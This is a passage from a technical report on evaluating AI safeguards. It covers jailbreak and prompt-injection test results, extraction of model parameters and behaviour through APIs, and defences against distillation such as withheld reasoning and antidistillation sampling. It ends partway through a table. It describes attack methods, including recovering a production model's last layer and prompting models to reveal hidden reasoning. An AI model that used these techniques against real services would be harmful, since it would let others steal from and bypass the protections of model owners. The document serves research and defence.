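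Breadth also matters when testing defences. Fable 5 gained a new classifier after one jailbreak technique prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that Anthropic fixed a known problem, but it doesn't measure how well the model would resist a technique that nobody has tried.

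### Harmless requests that the system refuses

A system that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test, so testers also need to count wrongly refused requests. Even a low error rate can affect many people. Suppose that 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99% of those but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It will block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks will be harmful.

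Developers also adjust this balance after release. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, while still barring work with possible harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Such a large cut suggests that the original setting had blocked a lot of legitimate work. After this change, jailbreak tests of the original setting no longer describe the system that people use.

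OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. It acknowledges that they can hinder harmless users, and it lets those users retry a request on a less capable model. The increase could come from better detection, a lower threshold for blocking, or both, so readers need a figure for wrongly refused requests to interpret it.

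### The UK principles

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* in 2025. The principles set out five steps for a developer to argue that its safeguards are good enough, but don't prescribe a set of attacks.

The developer first states what the safeguards must achieve, including which kinds of misuse they should prevent and which attackers they should withstand. It next describes the safeguards it plans to use. Then it gathers evidence that they work, for example by having skilled outsiders attack them. It also plans how to reassess them after release, when new jailbreaks may appear. Finally, it explains why the evidence and the plan together are sufficient.

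Suppose a company says that its chatbot's safeguards should stop a determined amateur from getting dangerous biological help. It has failed if an amateur breaks them in an afternoon, but if an expert with inside knowledge needs 30 hours, the company could argue that it has met the requirement, provided it can also detect and fix a jailbreak before it spreads. The principles let the company decide where to set the requirement, so a developer could set a low one, follow every step and still release weak safeguards. If the developer published its argument, outsiders could see what requirement it had set.

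The institute's own test results support its call for reassessment. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though finding them was becoming harder. For biological misuse, its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later, roughly a fortyfold increase. Two models are a small basis for a trend, and seven hours is still not long for a well-funded attacker.

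### Results from recent system cards

Companies usually publish a system card with a major language model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers fixed sets of jailbreaks, jailbreaks that develop over several turns of conversation, and prompt injection. The attacks in the fixed sets don't adapt to the model, which is the same weakness that Nasr and colleagues exposed in earlier tests.

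OpenAI reported the figures below for its own models. The figures for Anthropic's models come from an account of the Opus 5 system card by the news site The Decoder.

| Model | Attack | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks | Not listed | The model's refusals | Refused 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks | Not listed | The model's refusals | Refused 91.5% |
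| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's prompt injections | 15 | Not listed | 5.5% succeeded |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's prompt injections | 15 | Not listed | 2.8% succeeded |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's prompt injections | 15 | Not listed | 2.6% succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's prompt injections | 15 | Not listed | 2.0% succeeded |
| Claude Opus 5 | Prompt injections against a browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not listed | Anthropic's own software | 0% succeeded |

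No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser test's 129 scenarios. This is striking because OpenAI had said only months earlier that prompt injection might never be fully solved. But even if the scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2%, and real attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. After the improvement in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI saw resistance to jailbreaks fall in both GPT-6.2 models and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) review of the GPT-6.2 card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

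Anthropic releases its most capable model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Someone who jailbreaks Fable 5.2 on a cybersecurity request is therefore trying to get the answer Mythos 5.2 would give, and a test of one can't replace a test of the other. The extra safeguards probably matter less for prompt injection, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same in Gray Swan's test.

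Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the preceding version, Fable 5.1. It had deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers to block some harmless and borderline requests. They blocked fewer such requests than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

### Why figures from different developers rarely compare

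GPT-6 Astra's 91.5% refusal rate cannot meaningfully be read as an 8.5% attack success rate and compared with Fable 5's 2.8%, because the two tests involve different attacks. In OpenAI's test, a user seeks forbidden help with cybersecurity. In Gray Swan's test, a third party has 15 attempts to take over an agent that is working for someone else. Either model might have the lower attack success rate if both were given the same test.

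Two jailbreak scores may not be comparable either, because each developer chooses its own requests. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used a public set of harmful requests called StrongReject but removed those that all its models, even older ones, had handled safely. This makes differences between OpenAI's models easier to see, since easy requests push every score towards 100%. But another company's score on the full set would look better than OpenAI's even if its model were no safer. OpenAI also attributed some of GPT-5.2's errors to mistakes by the automatic grader, which are another source of difference between companies' scores.

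OpenAI applies stricter settings to accounts it considers higher risk. An outside tester who sends thousands of suspicious requests might end up testing those settings, while a careful attacker with a new account would face the ordinary ones.

Outsiders can avoid most of these problems by testing every model with the same attacks, number of attempts and judges, as the Italian study did for its three models. They still have to choose between fixed attacks and attacks adapted to each model, and each option has the same drawbacks as it does for image classifiers.

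## What an extraction test measures

An extraction test measures how much of a model an outsider could rebuild from thousands of its answers. The tests described so far look for inputs that make a model give wrong or harmful answers, but in an extraction test every answer may be correct and harmless. The result depends heavily on what counts as rebuilding the model.

### What the attacker wants from a copy

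Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separated three goals.

| Goal | What the copy has to do | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | Get the right answers | Somebody uses or sells the copy without paying to develop a model |
| Fidelity | Give the target's answers, including the wrong ones | An attacker uses the copy to prepare attacks on the target |
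| Functional equivalence | Match the target on every possible input | Both of these, and the attacker can inspect what the model has learned internally |

A high-fidelity copy helps an attacker prepare adversarial examples, which transfer more often between similar models. It also helps with membership inference, which works better when the copy's confidence closely follows the target's.

A functionally equivalent copy needn't have the same parameters as the target. In many networks, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights changes none of the outputs, so no set of queries can reveal which version the owner has. Jagielski and colleagues showed that checking equivalence is NP-hard even for someone who holds both models' parameters, so testers can't confirm it in general. In practice, they measure agreement on a sample of inputs.

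### Accuracy and fidelity

For a classifier, the two main scores are

task accuracy = share of test inputs on which the copy gives the correct label

fidelity = share of test inputs on which the copy gives the target's label

The invented image classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test images correctly. Suppose a tester builds two copies of it, A and B, and each labels 900 correctly. Copy A gives the same label as the target on 920 images, and copy B does so on 855. Both have a task accuracy of 90.0%, but A's fidelity is 92.0% and B's is 85.5%.

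This difference matters because two models this accurate would agree on most images anyway. The target makes 60 mistakes and each copy makes 100, so the target and either copy are both right on at least 840 images. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on about 850. Copy B has learned the task but hardly anything specific to this target. It gives the target's exact wrong label on at most 7 of the 60 images the target gets wrong, while copy A does so on at least 20.

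Either copy would work equally well for selling a cheap rival service, but copy A would be more useful for finding the target's weaknesses. A report that gave only task accuracy would not show this difference.

Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on the same labelled pictures of clothing, changing only the random choices made during training. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise. Even when they fixed the random choices, tiny variations in the graphics processor's arithmetic kept agreement on ordinary images to 93.7%. They concluded that an attacker who builds a copy by training it can't expect a perfect match, even with the target's own training data.

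The same researchers reached a fidelity of 97.6% against a more accurate classifier of house numbers, so 93.4% isn't a general ceiling. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tried 180 set-ups against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers and found a likely reason. Their copies matched the target's correct answers much more often than its mistakes, so a more accurate target allowed higher fidelity. A developer who improves a model's accuracy may therefore see fidelity rise in the next extraction test even though the interface reveals no more than before.

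### Recovering the parameters

Some attacks calculate the target's parameters directly. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, began with logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant β, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Rearranging this gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β

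If the service returns p as a confidence score, the customer knows everything in this equation except the d weights and β. Each query provides one equation, so d + 1 suitable queries are normally enough to determine the unknowns. For a model with 20 inputs, the customer would need only 21 confidence scores. The customer must also know what type of model it is, according to the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022).

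The equation doesn't work for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching questions. For these, Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence scores to tell the branches apart. They tested both methods on commercial services, using models that they had trained in their own accounts:

| Service | Model | Data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
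| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult (a public dataset) | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German credit records | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | A survey about steak | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

All four copies matched their targets on 100% of the inputs tested. At BigML's lowest prices at the time, the largest of these attacks would have cost between 40 cents and $20, depending on the customer's subscription.

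When the researchers assumed that a service returned only labels, they could still build copies that matched the target on more than 99% of possible inputs, but some types of model took up to 100 times as many queries. Testers who run an extraction test on a model that returns confidence scores therefore learn little about extracting the same model when it returns only labels.

Neural networks are much harder to recover, but Jagielski and colleagues did it for networks with a single hidden layer. A network with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy gave the same label as the target on all 10,000 test images. One with 100,000 parameters took about 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with the target on two images. Adversarial examples prepared on copies of this quality fooled the target every time. However, the method needed the network's raw scores to very high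 precision, and the researchers acknowledged that rounding the scores or returning only labels would defeat it. They also couldn't extend it to deeper networks, where small errors in one layer grow in the next.

Others are trying to recover networks from labels alone, as in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026). Researchers disagree about whether such methods stay practical as networks grow, as the title of *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) suggests.

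### One layer of a commercial language model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of a commercial language model through its interface, though nobody has recovered a whole model this way. The last layer turns the model's internal state into a score for every piece of text that could come next. Its width, called the hidden dimension, is a clue to the model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

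| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding the dimension | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission in advance and confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right, but asked the researchers not to publish those of the two GPT-3.5 models. The researchers recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. The recovered weights were almost identical to the real ones, apart from a transformation that doesn't affect the model's answers.

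The layer is a small part of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to other layers and no immediate practical consequences of learning this one. The result is still important because earlier methods of exact recovery worked only on small, simple networks, whereas this one obtained precise information about commercial models.

The attack by Carlini and colleagues also shows how much an interface setting can matter. It used two optional features: one let customers adjust how likely the model was to produce particular pieces of text, and the other returned the probabilities of the model's most likely choices. Allowing both in the same request made the attack about ten times cheaper. After Carlini and colleagues told the companies, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. A test through a plain chat window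 would have missed the weakness, so testers need to try every option that customers will have.

### Copying behaviour

In most extraction tests, the tester trains a copy on the target's answers rather than trying to recover the target's parameters. This process is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. *JudgeStealer* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between copying a model's behavior ("functionality extraction") and recovering parts of the model itself ("component extraction").

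Knockoff Nets is a well-known extraction method for image classifiers. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), it assumes an attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture, its training data or even what its labels mean. The attacker sends the target ordinary photographs from a public collection and trains a publicly available network on the answers. The assumptions favor the attacker in one respect, because the service has to return a full set of probabilities for every photograph.

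In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied text classifiers built on BERT, a language model Google had released publicly. They had none of the classifiers' training data, so they sent the classifiers text from Wikipedia.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target accuracy | Copy accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
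| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1% | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| The same, with more queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1% | 72.7% | 84.7% |

Even copies made using strings of random words reached accuracies of 90.1% and 76.3% on the first two tasks. Returning only labels, without probabilities, lowered the copies' accuracy by less than one percentage point. In parameter recovery, by contrast, hiding the scores can greatly increase the resources an attack needs or defeat it. A change to the interface can therefore protect a model's parameters but do little to stop someone from copying its behaviour.

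The number of queries an attack needs is a poor guide to how much it costs. Recovering ada's last layer took up to 20 million queries but cost only $4, because each request was tiny. Copying the classifier for sentence pairs took about 390,000 queries and cost nearly $400. A test report needs both figures so that readers can judge whether usage limits would stop the attack and whether it would be worth the money.

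Testing with a single query budget can also mislead. When Krishna and colleagues copied a model that judges whether a sentence is positive or negative, the copy reached 91.4% accuracy at the main budget. It reached 89.6% with a tenth of the queries and did not improve with ten times as many. An owner who saw only the result for the main budget might limit each customer to 60,000 queries, which would hardly have weakened the copy.

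Language models write free text, so testers can't just count matching labels. They usually measure capability with standard exam-style questions, and fidelity by comparing the wording of the copy's answers with the target's. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six extraction methods 1,000 queries each and found that the most capable copy wasn't the most faithful.

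Style may mislead human judges. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style and became better at following instructions, but fell well short of it in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Paid raters had trouble noticing the gap. The paper takes this gap as a sign that a strong underlying model protects its owner from imitators. But it also finds that a developer with an equally good underlying model can easily imitate a rival's behaviour, so the protection weakens as freely available models improve.

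### What the attacker could have done without the target

A copy's score means little without a baseline, which is the score the attacker could have reached without querying the target. In the BERT tests, always giving the more common answer to the yes-or-no questions would have scored 62.1%. The copy that cost $5 scored 66.8%, only 4.7 points above that baseline, and the target scored 76.1%.

A better baseline is a model trained in the same way on the same inputs, but with labels from another source. Jagielski and colleagues used one when they copied an image classifier that its owner had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. Their attacker had the 1.3 million public photographs in ImageNet. These figures count an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses:

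| Photographs used | Labels from | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of ImageNet | ImageNet | 83.50% | 84.96% |
| A tenth of ImageNet | The target | 84.81% | 86.36% |
| All of ImageNet | ImageNet | 93.70% | 95.11% |
| All of ImageNet | The target | 94.26% | 96.24% |

Fidelity alone can overstate how much an attacker has taken from the target. The attacker's model reached 96.24% fidelity, but a model trained without the target's answers reached 95.11%. Using those answers added about one point of fidelity and half a point of accuracy. Jagielski and colleagues still considered improvements of this kind significant, because the field had recently been gaining about one point a year on ImageNet by a stricter measure.

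### Whose data the attacker has

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, argue that the threat of model theft is often exaggerated because published tests give the attacker too much help. Many tests supply inputs from the same source as the target's training data, although collecting such data is one of the main costs that theft is supposed to avoid. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still describes this kind of setup, with each dataset split into 60% for training the target, 20% for the attacker and 20% for testing.

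Shafran and colleagues tested how much it helps attackers to have some of the target model's training inputs. They gave attackers different shares of those inputs and let them query the target for its outputs.

| Attacker's share of the training data | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Sentence-pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
| (The target itself) | 95.54% | 83.64% |

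Copies trained on the dataset's correct labels were about as good as copies trained on the target's answers. Using the target's answers didn't make training faster either, even when they included full probabilities, so the attacker's only benefit from querying the target was not having to label the data.

The labels an attacker gets by querying a model may not be worth much. Shafran and colleagues calculated that a commercial labelling service would charge $2,000 to $2,400 for all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images. One attack that needs no real images uses 20 million queries, so it would save money only if each query cost less than about a hundredth of a cent. An attacker who already had 3,000 suitable images would save money at any price below 80 cents a query.

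With only 250 queries, Jagielski and colleagues built a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 87.98% accuracy, against the target's 95.75%. But their attacker also had all 50,000 of the target's training images, without the labels, and learned a good deal from them. Ordinary training on the 250 labelled images alone reached only 53.35%. An extraction test that uses a weak attack can therefore greatly understate the risk, as a robustness test can.

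The critique is strongest for image classifiers whose training data is cheap to label. Shafran and colleagues accept that labelling some data, such as medical images, may cost more than querying a model. They also left out attacks that aim for fidelity. An attacker who wants to find a particular product's mistakes needs that product's answers, which a labelling service can't provide.

For text, the results of Krishna and colleagues are a partial counterexample, since queries made of random words and Wikipedia sentences were enough to make useful copies. Shafran and colleagues say some of these queries worked because they were similar to the target's data. The copies also started from a public language model that had already learned a great deal about English.

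Image generators may be making suitable data easier to get. *Attackers Can Do Better* used one to create artificial pictures of the right kinds of object. The resulting copies performed about as well as those from earlier attacks that used no real images, but required about a hundredth as many queries. This is consistent with the claim that an attacker needs relevant data, because the generator was trained on real photographs, but a developer shouldn't count on attackers being unable to get such data.

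The cost comparison probably favours the attacker more when the target is a language model, because people charge far more to write a detailed answer than to label a picture as a frog.

### Why published results rarely compare

In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that few of them report results an owner could use to judge a score. They sorted the attacks by what the attacker knows about the training data and the target's architecture, and by what the target returns. Of the 24 resulting combinations, the most popular contained at most 11 papers, and a quarter had none.

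Tests with the same name can rest on very different assumptions. *ML-Doctor* (2021), which assesses several privacy risks together, assumes that the attacker knows the target's architecture, whereas Knockoff Nets assumes that the attacker does not. Calling an attack "data-free" may mean that the attacker has no real images at all, or only that the copy never trains on any.

Many papers also left out basic facts. Only 7 of the 47 said whether the target had started from a pre-trained model, and only 18 said this about the copy. Six gave incomplete information about the target's architecture. No measure of success appeared in all 47 papers. Twelve reported how often adversarial examples transferred from the copy to the target, but their perturbation budgets ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, so the rates can't be compared.

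The papers also tested a narrow range of targets. All but two used CIFAR-10 or one of two collections of small greyscale images, and none tested the more advanced kinds of network that now do best on CIFAR-10. The owner of a large modern classifier can therefore learn little from published scores about what to expect.

### What a test report has to state

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers state the attacker's data, the architectures, any pre-trained models, what the target returns and the query budget, and that they report both accuracy and fidelity. The cost and baseline problems described above add two more items. A minimal report on copy A of the invented classifier might look like this:

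| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Version 7, which returns labels only |
| Target's accuracy | 94.0% on 1,000 test images |
| Attacker's aim | A rival product, or preparation for other attacks |
| Attacker's data | 22,000 public photographs of the same kinds of object, none used to train the target |
| Copy's design | A different architecture, starting from a public pre-trained model |
| Queries | 22,000, including 2,000 used to choose the training settings |
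| Cost of queries | $22 at the listed price |
| Copy's result | 90.0% accuracy, 92.0% fidelity |
| Same training with purchased labels | 88.0% accuracy, 86.5% fidelity, $880 for the labels |

The last row shows that an attacker could get within two points of the copy's accuracy without querying the target, so the target's answers add little to the quality of a rival product. But they cost a fortieth as much as purchased labels and raise fidelity by 5.5 points. If the owner raised the price to 4 cents a query, the attacker would save nothing on labels and would have less reason to steal the model for commercial use, though someone preparing adversarial examples might still pay for the higher fidelity.

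The 2,000 queries for choosing settings belong in the total because the attacker has to make them too, though some published budgets leave them out. The entry on overlap with the training data also needs to be checked, since public collections often share images by accident. A developer is better placed than an outside researcher to fill in such a table because, before release, the developer has the training data, a fixed version of the model and permission to attack it. Outsiders who test a commercial service often can't find out its accuracy or what it was trained on, the model may change while they are testing it, and copying it may infringe the owner's rights.

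## Whether a model's outputs can be made hard to learn from

If an extraction test shows that customers could build a good copy of a model, the developer can watch for customers who seem to be copying it and block them. The developer can also change the model's outputs so that a copy trained on them performs worse. Changing the outputs suits a release gate well because the developer can test the change before the model has any customers. Researchers disagree about whether this defense works against a determined copier.

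### The case for protecting the answers

Most of the recent work concerns language models that reason at length before they answer. The Frontier Model Forum's industry brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) lists copying from reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation. A trace shows how the model broke a problem into steps, so a copy trained on traces can learn more than one trained only on final answers.

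The brief also notes that a copy's quality depends partly on how many outputs the copier can collect. Usage limits reduce that number, but only for accounts the company can recognise and link together. Answers made hard to learn from are less useful to every copier from the first query, including one whose account looks ordinary.

AI companies also argue that copying is a safety risk, because a copy may pick up a skill such as finding flaws in software without the safeguards that the original developer built around it. Some people at these companies think engineering can do much to prevent this. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists in July that technology could solve the issue.

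In the basic test, the developer takes one starting model, trains one copy of it on protected answers and another on unprotected ones, and compares their scores. The developer also checks how much worse the protected answers are for customers.

### Withholding the reasoning

The most common defence is to return less information. For simple text classifiers, hiding the probabilities and returning only labels made almost no difference to the quality of a copy. Reasoning traces hold much more information than a list of probabilities, so withholding them could matter more. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models usually return the final answer in full but only a summary of the reasoning.

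OpenAI measured how much a summary holds back in an experiment for OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which came out on 20 November 2026. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), gives the details. A model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra carried out programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy on the summaries that a user would see and another on the full traces. It then gave both a little reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Two cybersecurity tests gave these scores:

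| Test | Stage | Copy trained on summaries | Copy trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

These scores come from the setting that allowed the longest reasoning, about 520,000 tokens by a weighted count (a token is a word or part of a word). With only about 16,000 tokens, the copy trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, compared with 13.6% for the copy trained on full traces. Full traces may mainly teach a model to use long reasoning, which would help little when its reasoning has to be short.

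Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a gap of similar size in ordinary software work. A copy trained on full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair real faults in software projects. A copy trained on summaries scored 71.8%, which means it failed about 44% more tasks.

Both experiments suggest that hiding the full trace makes a model somewhat harder to copy. They provide less evidence about how much a copier can learn from the summaries. Measuring that requires a baseline score from the same starting model trained without the target's outputs. If the baseline were 71%, the summaries would be nearly useless to a copier, but if it were 40%, they would provide most of the benefit of the full traces.

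### Testing whether hidden reasoning stays hidden

Withholding a reasoning trace helps only if customers can't prompt the model to reveal it. OpenAI tested this separately, with attacks meant to extract the model's reasoning about an earlier question and about the current one.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier question | 54.0% succeeded | 0.2% succeeded |
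| Reasoning about the current question | 22.9% succeeded | 0.9% succeeded |

Each figure is an average across six AI models used as attackers. The attackers adapted to the target's responses but had only the information available to an outside user. That makes this a much better test than a fixed list of requests, and the fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is far too large to dismiss as chance.

The cause of the fall is less clear, because OpenAI changed both the model and the safeguards. It trained the newer model to refuse requests for its reasoning, added classifiers that check inputs and outputs, and tied each trace to the conversation that produced it. If someone alters an earlier part of a conversation, the system now discards the reasoning that followed. OpenAI has also begun to apply some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. Testing the old model with the new safeguards would help separate the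 two effects.

An average can also hide one strong attacker. If the six attackers counted equally, a rate of 0.2% could mean that one succeeded 1.2% of the time and the others never did. A defence against extraction can still be valuable if it sometimes fails, because it limits how many traces attackers collect. During a campaign in July 2026, OpenAI received 16,000 requests for hidden reasoning in two days. If the rates in the table applied, a 54.0% success rate would have yielded about 8,640 traces and a 0.2% rate about 32, which is a poor basis for training a rival model. With a jailbreak, however, a single success may do the damage.

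These protections also create problems for some customers. According to 日本時事新聞, developers whose software shortens or edits a conversation as it goes along now lose the later reasoning, so the model has to redo it. This takes more time and money and may give a worse answer. Anthropic put its rate of wrongly blocked requests below 0.1% when it introduced similar protections, but OpenAI's report gave no such rate.

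O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to hiding the reasoning at all. He argues that users pay for those tokens and need them to follow what an AI agent is doing. The trace isn't always reliable, but it often shows the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and someone who sees that sign can stop the agent before it does damage. A summary may be enough for this purpose, but only if it preserves the warning signs. A developer could check that before release by giving people summaries of runs that went wrong and counting how many of the failures they notice.

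### How antidistillation sampling works

An owner who wants to keep showing a model's reasoning can try to make it poor training material. Researchers call this an output perturbation defence. The best-known example comes from *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025).

A language model writes one token at a time and picks each at random, according to probabilities that it calculates. Antidistillation sampling shifts these probabilities towards tokens that would harm a copy trained on them. The chance of choosing token t becomes proportional to

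exp( log p(t) / τ + λ × Δ(t) )

Here p(t) is the probability the target normally gives the token, and τ is the temperature, a standard setting that controls how varied the text is. Δ(t) estimates how much the token would harm a copy, and λ is the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, the target generates text as usual.

The owner doesn't know what model a copier will train, so it uses a small stand-in. It first picks a skill to protect, such as mathematics, and calculates which small change to the stand-in's parameters would make it worse at that skill. It then makes two versions of the stand-in, one moved slightly in that direction and the other slightly in the opposite direction. For each possible next token, the defence compares the two:

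Δ(t) = [ log p_worse(t) − log p_better(t) ] / 2h

where h is the size of the move. If the worse version finds a token more likely than the better version does, training on that token should push a copy towards being worse. The estimate needs only two extra passes through the small stand-in for each token, which keeps the cost low.

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the target would normally choose token A 60% of the time and token B 40% of the time, and that Δ is 0 for A and 2 for B. With λ at 0.1, B's share rises to 44.9%. With λ at 0.5, it rises to 64.4%, so the target usually writes the token it would normally choose less often. A low λ may do little to hinder someone copying the model, while a high λ makes the answers worse for all users.

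Savani and colleagues tested the trade-off between the target's accuracy and the copy's, using a target that scored 72% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. A copy trained on the target's ordinary answers scored up to 52%. They first made the target's text more random by raising the temperature, which lowered the target's accuracy by about 4% but left the copy's at about 52%. Antidistillation sampling lowered the target's accuracy by the same amount and reduced the copy's to as little as 40%.

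In another comparison, the target still scored 70%, but training on its traces left the copy worse than not training on them at all. Randomness alone had this effect only when the target's accuracy had fallen to 20%. The stand-in and the copy came from different model families, so the harm evidently carried over to a model the owner hadn't planned for.

This is good evidence that text can be made harmful to train on without becoming useless to read. But a customer who pays for a model's best answers will notice a loss of accuracy, and the loss is not always as small as 4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a drop of about 20% in the target's accuracy bought a drop of about 40% in the copy's, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

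### Paraphrases, false answers and missing steps

Simpler changes to the answers have done badly. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine defence settings, using 10,000 questions about mathematics, programming and general tasks. The attacker was as simple as possible. It asked each question once and trained a copy on whatever came back. These are the strongest settings of the main defences:

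| Defence | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HumanEval+ (programming) | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| A second model rewords every answer freely | 69.4% | Within 3% of no defence | Within 3% of no defence |
| Plausible false answers to 30% of questions | Within about 3% of no defence | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| Final answers without the reasoning | 31.4% | No loss | Within 7% of no defence |

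Rewording had no consistent effect at any strength. False answers made the copy slightly worse at conversation, but using them meant deliberately misleading customers on nearly a third of their questions. The improvement in programming was four problems out of 164, so it is probably chance. Jiang also limited the length of answers, with little effect.

Removing the reasoning was the only change that made a large difference, and only for mathematics. A worked solution contains steps that the final number doesn't, whereas the code a customer asks for already contains most of the reasoning needed to write it. The company can't leave out the code without refusing the request. Removing the steps also hurts students and researchers who want to see how the model reached its answer.

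Jiang's results may make the defences look weaker than they are. The copy started as a capable model, and the main score, which Jiang calls distillation effectiveness, divides the result with a defence by the result without one. It takes no account of what the model could do before copying. Suppose a model scores 66% when trained without the target, 68% when trained on unprotected answers and 67% when trained on protected ones. Jiang's ratio is 0.985, which looks like a useless defence. A better measure is the share of the benefit that the copier keeps:

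share kept = (score with protected answers − score without the target) / (score with unprotected answers − score without the target)

In this example the copier keeps half the benefit. The ratios for programming may therefore be high partly because the starting model had little left to learn from the target.

Even so, Jiang is right that checking the collected answers for errors, or asking the same question several times, can only improve on the simplest attack. A defence that fails against the simplest attack therefore has little chance against a more careful attacker.

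### Who the defence is supposed to stop

Nearly all tests of output perturbation have used an attacker like Jiang's. Libon and colleagues compare this with early work on adversarial examples, when defences passed tests against fixed attacks and later failed against adaptive ones. They propose that every test describe the attacker in three parts.

| Part of the description | Meaning | Value in their case study |
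|---|---|---|
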